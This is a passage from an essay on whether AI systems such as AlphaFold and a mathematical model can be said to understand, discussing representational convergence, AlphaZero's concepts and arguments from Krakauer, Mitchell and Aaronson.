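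Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, notes that logicians have found deep links between proofs and programs, and hopes that work on how people understand programs will help with proofs. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud as they maintained software. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because the programmer has to know what changing a line will do. Researchers could test the mathematical model in the same way, by removing an assumption from one of its theorems and asking it which step then fails and whether a weaker result survives.

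### How alien the models are

The mathematical model has a better claim to understanding than AlphaFold, but its ideas look more human. One possible explanation is that good models of the same world end up alike, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues called the "Platonic representation hypothesis" in 2024. They compared which items each model represents as similar, and found that image models and language models matched more closely as they improved. They argued that images and text both record the same reality, so systems that learn enough from either will tend to represent it in the same way.

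*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* gives this some support with evidence from sound and brain recordings, and so does Shani and colleagues' finding that models' categories resemble people's. Schut and colleagues cite earlier research that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied those concepts from people.

But systems that predict well don't have to represent things the same way. Liu and colleagues' two networks both predicted orbits accurately, although one represented the shape of the ellipse and the other the force. What a system represents also depends on what it needs. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero has no reason to finish a game quickly, while a tired human does, and that people often choose a safe move over the best one.

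If convergence continues, the phrase "nonhuman form of understanding" will fit future models less well. They would have many of our concepts, some of their own, and gaps in unexpected places. But our search for their concepts would be biased, because people recognise familiar ideas most easily and may dismiss an unfamiliar one as noise or a badly written proof. This is a good reason to test whether a concept can be taught to other networks as well as to people, as Schut and colleagues did.

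### Whether the word fits

Krakauer himself has given an argument against stretching the meaning of words. He told Nautilus that a car can move faster than a person on an even surface, but that nobody would say it runs faster. He was talking about intelligence, but the point also applies to understanding, since a machine may perform a task better than people without using the abilities people use.

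"Running" refers to a particular way of moving, however, while "flying" is less strict, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. An experiment can't decide whether understanding is more like running or flying. It is more useful to ask what people will expect if we use the word. Someone told that AlphaFold understands how proteins bind will expect it to notice when a pocket no longer suits the ligand. Models of its kind often don't, so the word would mislead her. If we say that OpenAI's model understands Sauer's trick, she will expect it to use the trick on new problems, and it did.

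Others object that refusing to say that language models "understand" is human-centred, and they have a point about some of the reasons given. In the same interview, Krakauer contrasted parsimony (explaining as much as possible with few resources) with what he called the "megamony" of machine learning. But people value short explanations partly because they can't remember long ones. Krakauer and colleagues write that compact, efficient solutions are the mark of intelligence for "our cognitively limited species". A system with vastly more memory might not need some of our simplifications.

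That weakens the case for demanding compression as an end in itself, but not the case for demanding correct answers to what-if questions, because whether a drug binds to an altered protein doesn't depend on who is asking. If a machine correctly predicted the effect of every such change using a million separate regularities, it would be hard to dismiss it just because no person could hold them all in mind.

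Mitchell thinks that human-like concepts matter for AI systems that have to work with people, while scientific discovery may benefit from concepts we don't have. The first claim is easy to accept, because a doctor who uses a diagnostic program needs to know what its diagnosis is based on and when to overrule it. She can't know either if the program relies on concepts she doesn't understand.

Biologists can test one of AlphaFold's structures in the laboratory without sharing its concepts. Mathematicians can similarly use Lean to check a proof without understanding its ideas, but they usually also want ideas that they can use elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers, if and when they understood them. The alternative, he adds, is to leave the understanding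 and the applications to AI models as well.
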